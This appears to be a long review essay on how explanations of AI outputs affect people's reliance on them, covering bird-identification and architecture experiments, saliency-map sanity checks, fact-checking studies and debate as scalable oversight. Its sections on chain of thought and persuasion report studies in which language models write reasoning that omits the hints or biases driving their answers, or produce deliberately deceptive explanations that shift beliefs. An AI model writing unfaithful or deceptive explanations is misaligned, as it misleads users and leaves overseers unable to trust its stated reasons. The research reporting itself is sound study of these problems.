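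The goldfinch description is accurate, but it helps only if she checks it against the photograph. If she just recalls that goldfinches are yellow, the description will seem to confirm the label. It also won't help if the photograph shows another small yellow species.

### The bird experiment

The 136 participants came from birding and conservation groups and from Prolific. The researchers used a six-bird test to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each participant then identified twelve birds, first alone and then with the AI's label and an explanation. The label and the explanation could each be right or wrong, and each of the four combinations covered three birds, so the AI's label was right half the time.

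About half the participants saw written descriptions, and the others saw the three photographs the AI treated as most similar to the bird in question. The photographs counted as a correct explanation if all three showed the species the AI had named, and as an incorrect one if at least two showed other species. In one incorrect explanation, the AI correctly labelled a Nashville warbler, but the photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

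*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison et al., 2025) appears to analyse the same 136 people. The AI alone named 50% of the birds correctly. With its help, experts improved from 48% to 57% when given descriptions and from 46% to 55% when given photographs, so they did better than they or the AI did alone. On their own, non-experts named only 6% to 8% of the birds. With the AI they reached 46% with descriptions and 43% with photographs, slightly less than if they had copied every label.

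The next table uses two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance measures how often people switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance measures how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

| | AI reliance, correct explanation | AI reliance, incorrect explanation | Self-reliance, correct explanation | Self-reliance, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
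| Experts, photographs | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Non-experts, photographs | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Experts, descriptions | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Non-experts, descriptions | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Incorrect photographs made non-experts much less likely to accept right advice (p = 0.01). The clearest effect on experts was beneficial. When the AI was wrong, they kept their right answers about twice as often with incorrect photographs as with correct ones (p < 0.001). Three matching pictures of the wrong species evidently persuaded some experts to give up a right answer. Whether the written descriptions were correct made little difference to either group. Non-experts' self-reliance was near zero, but this is weak evidence because they had few right answers to give up.

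Morrison and colleagues call the gap between the ratios for correct and incorrect explanations "deception of reliance". I think the term is unfair to the participants. When the advice was right, 90% of the incorrect sets of photographs showed a mixture of species, and it is sensible to doubt an AI whose examples contradict its label. The doubt didn't help because the researchers had made incorrect explanations equally common with right and wrong advice. In ordinary use, mixed examples might well accompany errors more often, as the AI's mistakes on similar cases did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The same doubt would then improve decisions.

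A few incorrect explanations pointed to the right answer. The AI labelled one Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three similar photographs showed Tennessee warblers. The photographs counted as incorrect because they didn't match the AI's label, though an expert could have used them to identify the bird. Cases like this may partly explain why experts performed better with incorrect photographs.

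The researchers also varied how assertive the wording was. Some explanations said that the bird was "definitely" the named species, others that it "might be", and the rest were neutral. Tone had no significant effect on either ratio with either kind of explanation (p-values from 0.58 to 0.86). However, each participant saw only four explanations in each tone, and the tone was unrelated to whether the AI was right. When asked about tone, 31 participants commented on matching it to the AI's confidence. Doing so would make tone informative, but the experiment didn't test this.

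### Who is affected most

Of the factors that might change the effect of an incorrect explanation, expertise had the best support in the 2025 analysis. The correctness of the explanation had a larger effect on non-experts' acceptance of right advice than on experts' (p = 0.001). Non-experts' accuracy was about 49% with either correct descriptions or correct photographs, but it fell to 43% with incorrect descriptions and 37% with incorrect photographs. Experts' accuracy stayed above the AI's 50% in every condition.

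Spitzer and colleagues also asked participants whether they preferred to think in words or in images. With written descriptions, people who preferred words scored 63.5% when the description was correct and 51.0% when it was incorrect, compared with 50.0% and 44.1% for people who preferred images. It's plausible that incorrect text lowers scores most for the people who pay the most attention to it.

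I wouldn't choose explanations based on thinking style, though. Only 69 people saw descriptions, and dividing them by thinking style leaves small groups. The article splits the people who preferred words into experts, who scored 60.7% with correct descriptions, and non-experts, who scored 50%. Those two figures can't average to the group's overall 63.5%, so at least one of the three must be wrong. The researchers also warn that psychologists dispute whether such styles are real and measurable.

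Neither paper can show whether an incorrect explanation is worse than none, because every participant saw an explanation with every label.

### What people know afterwards

People can learn from an AI's explanation and still use what they learned when they no longer have the AI's help. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people who saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation learned more than people who got only minimal feedback on their answers (0.342 against 0.138 on the paper's measure of learning). A replication with 270 people had the same result. People might learn mistakes from a wrong explanation in the same way.

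Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who had to recognise Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings. Everyone classified six photographs alone, then twelve more in one of four groups, then another six alone. For the middle twelve, one group had no AI, and the other three saw labels from GPT-4o, a language model. One of these three groups got no explanation, one got correct explanations and one got incorrect explanations. The labels were always right. The incorrect explanations mentioned features visible in the photograph but described a different style.

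| | Before | With the AI | Afterwards, alone | Describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Label only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the task, people with incorrect explanations were less accurate than people with correct ones (p = 0.021), so they sometimes rejected a correct label. They weren't significantly less accurate than people who saw only the label. *Explanations Considered Harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles even when the advice was accurate.

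The test results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's procedural knowledge, meaning their ability to do the task themselves. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored nine points lower afterwards than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.085). The group with incorrect explanations had also started almost seven points lower, so most of the gap was there before anyone saw an explanation. Their scores rose by 11 points over the experiment, compared with 14 for the other two groups with AI.

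The researchers also point to the fall in accuracy when people lost the AI. Compared with the group that never had it, accuracy fell by an extra 13.1 points after incorrect explanations, 12.9 after labels alone and 10.4 after correct explanations. Most of this fall must come from losing an assistant that was always right. The first two figures are almost identical, so by this measure incorrect explanations did no more damage than labels alone.

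The last column is better evidence of harm. Participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions, in good agreement with two human raters. People who had seen incorrect explanations gave worse descriptions than people who had seen only labels (p = 0.046 after correction for several tests), though not significantly worse than either of the other groups. They seem to have learned to sort the buildings while picking up some false ideas about why each building belonged to its style. The twelve correct labels may have protected their performance by working much like an answer key. An AI that was sometimes wrong would have protected it less.

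It isn't clear how long such false ideas last. The session averaged about fifteen minutes, so people described the styles soon after reading the explanations. A test a week later would be far more informative about trainees who learn a job with AI advice.

### False about the world, or false about the model

The explanation of the cerulean warbler makes three separate claims:

- The bird in the photograph has a grey head.
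- Cerulean warblers have grey heads.
- The model chose the label because of the grey head.

A reader can check the first claim by looking at the photograph, but checking the second takes knowledge or a field guide. In the architecture experiment's incorrect explanations, the first claim was true and only the second was false, and participants could open a description of the styles to find the mistake. Both claims are about the world, and a reader with the right knowledge or reference can often catch a false one.

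The third claim is about the model, and it could be false even if this bird and all cerulean warblers had grey heads. The model might have relied on the leaves in the background, and a reader couldn't learn that from the photograph or the field guide. The reasons that language models write for their answers can be wrong in the same way.

The two kinds of fault can also occur separately. The system in the bird experiment chose similar photographs by comparing features that a neural network had extracted from them. The bunting, the chat and the redstart may therefore have shown accurately which birds the model treated as similar, although they counted as an incorrect explanation in the experiment. Conversely, an accurate description of the named species could have been unrelated to how the model chose the label.

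Most experiments with deliberately incorrect explanations test false claims about the world, rather than false accounts of how the AI reached its decision. Other studies have tested whether explanation methods that score higher on computed measures of faithfulness also help people more. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), neither kind of study has established whether an explanation's degree of faithfulness affects how well people understand an AI's decisions.

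### Testing whether a heatmap depends on the model

A saliency map that reflects the model should change if the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image using the trained model.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image.
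3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until every weight is random and the model has lost everything it learned.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by checking whether the same pixels still rank highest.

If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new copy of the model until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The copy can do no better than guess on new images, because the labels it learned had nothing to do with the pictures. The researchers argue that a map that looks the same for both models doesn't explain the link between an image and its label, such as a CT scan and its diagnosis.

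Simple gradient maps passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in one of the network's later layers to produce a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from both failed methods barely changed, however much of the model was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Such a map looks convincing because it outlines the object, where people expect the evidence to be.

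Some methods failed to the eye but not by every numerical measure. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Take a model with two pixels,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and an image in which the first pixel is 5 and the second is 0. Suppose the trained weights are 2 and −3, and the random ones are −1 and 4.

| | Trained model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −3) | (−1, 4) |
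| Gradient × pixel value | (10, 0) | (−5, 0) |

The gradient changes completely. The product changes sign, but a heatmap that shows only the size of each value highlights the first pixel and leaves the second dark both times. The second pixel stays dark whatever the model has learned, because it is black in the image. In one experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible in such maps after they randomised several blocks of the network.

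*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the task. Its experiments trained a model to classify only one object in images that contained more than one, so a good map should highlight that object and leave the others dark. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. A method that fails on ordinary photographs may therefore still be informative when the image contains something irrelevant to the task.

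Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove that a map is faithful either, because a map could change whenever the weights do and still mark the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports little similarity between a new image classifier's maps before and after the weights were randomised, and presents this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights.

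### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Another way to test a heatmap is to compare it with regions that experts have outlined. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues did this for seven saliency methods on chest X-rays. One of their measures was the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area the two cover. If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels and the map marks 150, with 50 in common, the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

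Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located the abnormalities significantly less well than a human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the benchmark was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, which a radiologist might most want help with. Grad-CAM also tended to be more accurate when the model was more confident.

This comparison measures how well a map locates the disease, not how faithfully it shows what the model used. If a model detects a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it, a faithful map will mark the tube and score badly. A map that always highlighted the middle of the lungs might score better without depending on the model. A low score therefore means that the map locates the disease poorly, but it doesn't show whether the error comes from the map or the model.

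In 2024, Jiajin Zhang and colleagues tested more directly how closely the maps followed the model's predictions. They made subtle changes to chest X-rays and found that the maps often stayed much the same when the prediction changed, and could change when the prediction didn't.

### What suppliers can check and readers can't

An analyst who receives only one heatmap can't see the fault that Adebayo and colleagues found, because it shows up only beside a second map from a randomised copy of the model. Inspecting the map won't help her much. If it highlights the damaged roof, it will look right whether or not the model used the roof. If it highlights the swimming pool, the model may have relied on the pool, in which case she should doubt the grade, or the map may be wrong about the model, in which case she could be doubting a good grade. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that unfaithful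 explanations can cause this kind of misplaced distrust.

She could learn more if the software let her cover the pool and run the model again to see whether the grade changed. She might also notice that the model produces different explanations for the same image on different occasions, another fault that *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes. But few people with a queue of images will rerun the model or compare its explanations.

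Whoever supplies the explanations is therefore responsible for checking that they are faithful. The supplier has the model and can randomise it, retrain it or alter its inputs thousands of times before anyone relies on the result. The checks should use the images and labels of the actual task, since a method can pass on one task and fail on another. If a method fails, the supplier shouldn't present its output as the reason for the AI's answer, even if users like it.

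Suppliers also need to check claims about the world, because non-experts are the most affected by false ones and the least able to recognise them. They should measure how often the explanation is wrong when the advice is right, because in those cases it can lead people away from a correct answer. If mixed or contradictory examples turn out to accompany errors, the software could present them as a warning that the label may be wrong. It should also describe the examples plainly as "photographs the system treats as similar", which a supplier can test, rather than "why this is a Nashville warbler", which is more than three photographs can show.

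## Do explanations written by language models help people decide?

Explanations written by language models make people more likely to accept an answer, and in most experiments this happens whether the answer is right or wrong. People reject more wrong answers when they also get sources to check, although many never open them.

Attribution methods such as LIME compute an explanation from the model's behaviour, which restricts what the explanation can be, but a language model doesn't have this restriction. It can use the analyst's photographs to write a causal story, a before-and-after comparison or an estimate of how much of the roof is missing, and it can write each of these to support either "major damage" or "minor damage". Morrison and colleagues had to find a participant who had made a particular mistake before they could show an explanation for it, whereas a language model can write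 one on request.

Written explanations also have an advantage over heatmaps because they can contain facts that the reader lacks. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked people whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The explanation for the right answer, "no", gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 440 million, so a reader who accepted the figures could work out the answer herself. The explanation for the wrong answer gave almost the same figures, and a careful reader could have used them to refute that answer.

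### Stated reasons and actual reasons

An explanation written by a language model gives reasons to think an answer is correct, but it may not describe how the model reached that answer. Experiments on chain of thought, the reasoning that models write before answering, show that this reasoning can differ widely from the process that produced the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In some prompts, the right option in every example was (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on new questions where it was wrong, and they wrote plausible reasons for choosing it. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer and found only one that mentioned the bias.

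Models trained to reason at length do better on such tests but still often fail them. In 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen gave models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so longer reasoning is not more likely to include what influenced the answer.

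Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found much lower rates of unfaithful reasoning in 2025 when they asked models ordinary questions without hints. They asked whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. A model that answers "yes" to both, with sensible-looking reasons each time, probably leans towards "yes" without giving that as a reason. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. These results are compatible with Anthropic's because Anthropic's percentages cover only answers that an outside influence had already changed, while Arcuschin's cover all the question pairs, most of which contained no such influence.

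Written reasoning is probably more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model can't easily hide its reasons on problems too hard to solve without writing out the steps. Most people see a short paragraph that the model adds to an answer it already has, and this argument doesn't apply to those explanations.

Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. In the 2026 thesis, Sun tests whether the existing measures for chain of thought are reliable and proposes two ways of generating written explanations that stay closer to the model's prediction process. Sun also points out that an unfaithful explanation can hide how a model fails and give the reader unwarranted confidence in it.

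Most experiments on readers test written explanations as arguments about the case rather than as descriptions of the model. The researchers often choose an answer and have a model write an explanation for it.

### Explanations compared with sources

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. Each person judged 20 claims in one of five conditions, with 16 people in each. Some saw only the claim, some saw ten passages that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had generated from the same passages. The model's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

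| Correct judgements | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations and 73% with passages. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when the model was wrong, people with explanations did worse than if they had guessed. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed anything wrong.

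People were 8 points more accurate with the explanation than with passages when the model was right, but 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way at any error rate, explanations would lead to higher accuracy than passages as long as the model was wrong less than about 30% of the time. That favours explanations from today's better models, but people would find the remaining errors harder to catch.

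Si and colleagues tested too few people (16 per condition) to conclude, as they do, that adding explanations to passages has no benefit over passages alone. Weighting the figures in the table by the model's 78% accuracy gives the combination an overall accuracy of about 77%, the highest of the five conditions. On claims the model got right, its gain over passages alone narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The combination took 2.7 minutes per claim, so it saved no time.

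Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment that used clickable links. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious assistant whose responses came from ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each participant saw both right and wrong answers in four formats: with an explanation, with three sources, with both, and with neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

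| People who agreed with Theta | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong, while sources raised it only when Theta was right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the protection the sources had provided.

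Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, they rated explanations almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). This was partly because of the questions, since people found the wrong answers more believable even without an explanation.

Theta, the assistant in the experiment, was right only half the time, which favours whatever makes people cautious. Showing sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy, 52.6%. If people agreed at the same rates with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, showing sources and explanations together would give the highest accuracy, about 74%, compared with 69% for sources alone.

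Opening a source seemed to help, but participants did so on only 26% of the occasions when they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. Participants chose whether to open sources, so the gap may partly reflect that more careful people opened them. Most people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer.

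People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, like the one about Brazil (69.7% of the time), than when it was consistent (83.3%). But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and they did so by accident. Something else about those three questions could account for the difference, as with the burnt-down house in the study by Morrison and colleagues.

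### When the evidence is already on the screen

People check an AI's answer far more when checking is easy. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, participants could click to open either of two evidence documents beside the AI's verdict. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both for every claim they assessed.

Each participant saw eight claims with verdicts from Qwen2.5, an open language model, and chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group got reasons for the verdict. Another got reasons for the model's certainty, and these reasons pointed to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. A third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

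| People who used the AI's prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| With reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| With reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, but the experiment was designed to detect medium-sized effects. Giving reasons for the verdict raised use of the prediction by about 3 points when it was right and 4 when it was wrong, which is consistent with either a small persuasive effect or none. Earlier experiments had found more over-reliance, so the researchers suggest that access to the evidence protected people from being misled by the explanations. That may be true, but this experiment can't test it because every group had the evidence.

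People read less when they were given explanations. Of those who got none, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups that got explanations. Those groups evidently used the explanation as a summary. This saves time when the summary is accurate, but if it misrepresents the documents, a reader who stops there can't find out.

Explaining uncertainty in words proved difficult. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model rated it false with 31% certainty, partly because the evidence contained the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested". Those words came from a headline denying that a professor had made the claim. Some participants called explanations of this type contradictory and confusing.

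The outcome measure also differs from those in the other experiments because participants never had to say whether the claim was true. Someone who suspected that the AI was right but wanted to make sure would choose more research, and the researchers would count that as not using the prediction.

### Explanations written to mislead

Someone who wants to spread a false belief can ask a language model for reasons to support it. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such reasons persuade people. In the study, 1,192 Americans rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. Half the participants saw only the verdict, while the other half also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had written by completing the phrase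 "This is FALSE because" or "This is TRUE because". About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

For false news headlines, a wrong verdict from the model raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The effects are large for a model that was already outdated when the preprint appeared, though the researchers kept only explanations that passed several filters, as a careful propagandist would.

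*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, the 2025 version, reports as its main result that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. This difference may be due more to the rating scale than to the explanations. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. If people lean towards the truth at the start, deception will produce bigger changes even when both kinds of explanation are equally convincing. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

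The preprint also mislabels one of its example trivia statements. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The explanation it labels deceptive says the box is bright orange for visibility, which is correct. The error doesn't directly affect the main results, which concern news headlines, but it shows how hard it is to label a set of explanations correctly as true or false.

Few personal traits protected people from deceptive explanations. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference, and people who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. But people believed false headlines less when the explanation, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. Such flawed logic made no significant difference to belief in true headlines.

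### What experienced players look for

Skilled, motivated people use AI advice much better than these results suggest. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built by different entrants. In the part that tested advice, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer.

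The teams were right 42.8% of the time alone and 81.7% with the agents. A randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time, and always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6%. The teams and agents thus achieved complementary performance by a wide margin. The question writers had aimed for this result by exploiting the weaknesses of both people and AI, so the benefit may be smaller on everyday tasks.

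Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This is a correlation, because nobody randomized the explanations. Agents that quoted the right clues may also have been better agents or had easier questions. In one game, two agents disagreed, and the one with the lower confidence score had based its explanation on clues in the question. A player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", and the team switched to the correct answer.

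However, teams seldom relied on explanations when they revised an answer. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted that teams relied on agreement between the agents in 54.8% of these cases, the players' own knowledge in 35.0% and an explanation in 4.4%.

Gor and colleagues also compared the features that predicted whether an agent was right with those that predicted whether players chose its answer. A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question was among the best predictors of a right answer. Players' choices depended more on whether the explanation contained quotations and resembled the wording of the question. Only grounding in evidence ranked highly for both. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also relied on a surface cue, treating evidence with statistics as more credible although they couldn't see who had published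 it. A model can easily supply quotation marks and numbers, so these cues may lose what value they have.

Even these players had trouble when an agent repeated their mistake. In 31 cases, one agent agreed with the team's wrong answer while the other offered help towards the right one. The teams kept their first answer in 64.5% of these cases.

### Answers that people could not have produced

The quiz players knew a lot about the subject. As models become more capable, people will more often have to judge answers to questions they could not have answered themselves. Researchers on scalable oversight study how people can do this.

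In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they went beyond one exchange with the model. Part of the gain may have come from people simply answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can answer every question the person can.

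Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that most people would know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model's guess was right on three of the four. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% people would have got by copying the model's guesses.

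Each person faced one question on which the model's guess was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people still ended up with the right answer. The researchers read those 72 conversations and found that in 20, the model had supported the right answer this time and stuck to it. In 40, people had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Self-contradiction was also the most common reason readers gave in Si and colleagues' study for correctly rejecting an explanation. Contradictions are a useful cue, but a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently won't produce them.

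In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online to check them. Half also got a list of questions to research from GPT-4, such as what exactly a Lojban verb means.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
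| The same, with suggested research questions | 73% |
| Online research alone (10 people) | 73% |

People who did hours of research did no better than they could have by copying GPT-4's answers. After the research, they were more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms three minor points in an argument may feel that she has confirmed its conclusion.

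Another possible explanation is that web searches are also misleading on the questions that mislead GPT-4. In that case, people would have grown more confident in the wrong answer even if they hadn't seen it first. The group that did its own research could help show which explanation is right, because its members had no AI answer to confirm. But it had only ten members, and their scores ranged widely. Two scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another scored 50%.

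### Arguments for both sides

One remedy is to give readers the case for and against an answer. Si and colleagues tried this by asking GPT-3.5 to explain why each claim was true and, separately, why it was false. Readers' accuracy rose from 35% with one explanation to 56% with two on claims the model had judged wrongly, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it had judged correctly.

At those rates, showing arguments for both sides would give better overall accuracy than showing a single explanation only if the model were wrong more than 40% of the time. Readers of a single explanation also saw the model's verdict, while readers of both arguments had to choose without it. Hiding the verdict may therefore account for some of the accuracy gained when the model was wrong and some of the accuracy lost when it was right.

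Readers often had an easy way to choose. In about 27% of the reasons they gave, they said that both arguments ended up supporting the same answer, because GPT-3.5 couldn't make a case for the other side. A model that argued better would not have given readers this clue. The arguments did disagree about a false claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers by number of wins. One put him third and the other fifth. Both sounded equally sure, and the reader had no way to tell which was right.

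In a debate, each side can also respond to the other. If a false argument is harder to defend than to expose, a judge may recognise the right answer even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about long stories. Two copies of a strong language model read the story and argued for opposite answers before a judge who hadn't read it. Software marked quotations that matched the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

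Khan and colleagues also tested "consultancy", in which one model argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. But in debates, where a second model argues back, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

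How much debate appears to help depends on the comparison. A judge who always agrees with an assigned consultant scores 50%, which is easy to beat. In ordinary use, however, a model argues for the answer it considers best, so a judge who always agrees is right as often as the model is. If the model is right 95% of the time, a debate that brings judges to 88% accuracy would make their decisions worse. Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran this tougher comparison in 2024 with weak language models as judges and found that debate had no consistent advantage overall. It helped when the model was wrong and hurt when the model was right, as arguments for both sides did in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

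In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the human judges read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. They were more accurate than the other half when the model's guess was wrong (p < 0.001), and not clearly less accurate when it was right. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. In 2025, the researchers knew of no published test in which any oversight method had helped human judges more than a frontier model arguing for its own answer.

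Debate has purposes other than beating q. An overseer who suspects that a model is deceiving her can't assume that q is high, especially on questions where deception would benefit the model, so the results on wrong answers matter most to her.

The main doubt about debate is whether truth has an advantage in argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The study found no consistent advantage for the truth across several frontier models. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative.

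Those conversations had only one advocate, so they show the danger that debate is meant to counter rather than a failure of debate. Other results from the same experiments are more hopeful: later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments, and very large changes of belief were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy than for it. A second advocate can evidently reverse the effect of the first, at least when the facts support the second and the listener hears it out.

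The judges in Khan's debates could also see which quotations really came from the story, while the readers of the two arguments about Joe Torre had no such check on the sources. A line marked as genuine from the official list of managers would have settled whether Torre ranked third or fifth, however well either side argued.

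## Which way of explaining suits a given decision?

No single way of explaining AI outputs has worked best across tasks. The choice depends mainly on what the decision-maker can check and how much time she has, but also on whether she is supposed to learn the task. Some of the more promising designs omit the recommendation, the weaker parts of the explanation, or the whole explanation.

Suppose an AI would grade a house as "major damage". The main designs would show the analyst different things.

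| Design | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Features | The grade and a heatmap over one corner of the roof |
| Examples | The grade and photographs of houses the system treats as similar |
| Contrast | The grade and why it is "major" rather than "minor", the grade most people would give |
| Selection | The grade and a heatmap that fades out regions people consider irrelevant |
| Deciding first | The photographs alone, then the AI's grade once she has chosen her own |
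| Evidence only | Signs for and against each of the four grades, with no recommendation |
| Record | The grade and how often the AI was right about similar houses |

### Features or examples

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* offers the most direct comparison of feature-based and example-based explanations. 274 people named the birds in twelve photographs, using reference pictures of the species, and could change each answer after seeing the AI's. The AI named seven of the twelve correctly. One group saw only the AI's answers. Besides the answers, a second group saw SHAP highlights, a third saw the two most similar training photographs, and a fourth saw those two photographs with highlights on them.

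| | Right at first | Right at the end | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Examples made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and none of the explanations worked better than showing the AI's answer alone. Combining examples with highlights was no better than showing examples alone, perhaps because the highlights repeated the same information.

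In a second task, participants had to predict the AI's answer from the explanation. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, people shown examples predicted its answer 33.6 percentage points more often than people shown features. So examples helped people predict the AI's answers but did not help them reject its errors. This part of the study used only four photographs.

Examples had looked much better in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which labelled them with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The bird experiment left those labels out to keep the information in the two kinds of explanation equal. This difference could explain the conflicting results, and it suggests that the labels mattered more than the pictures.

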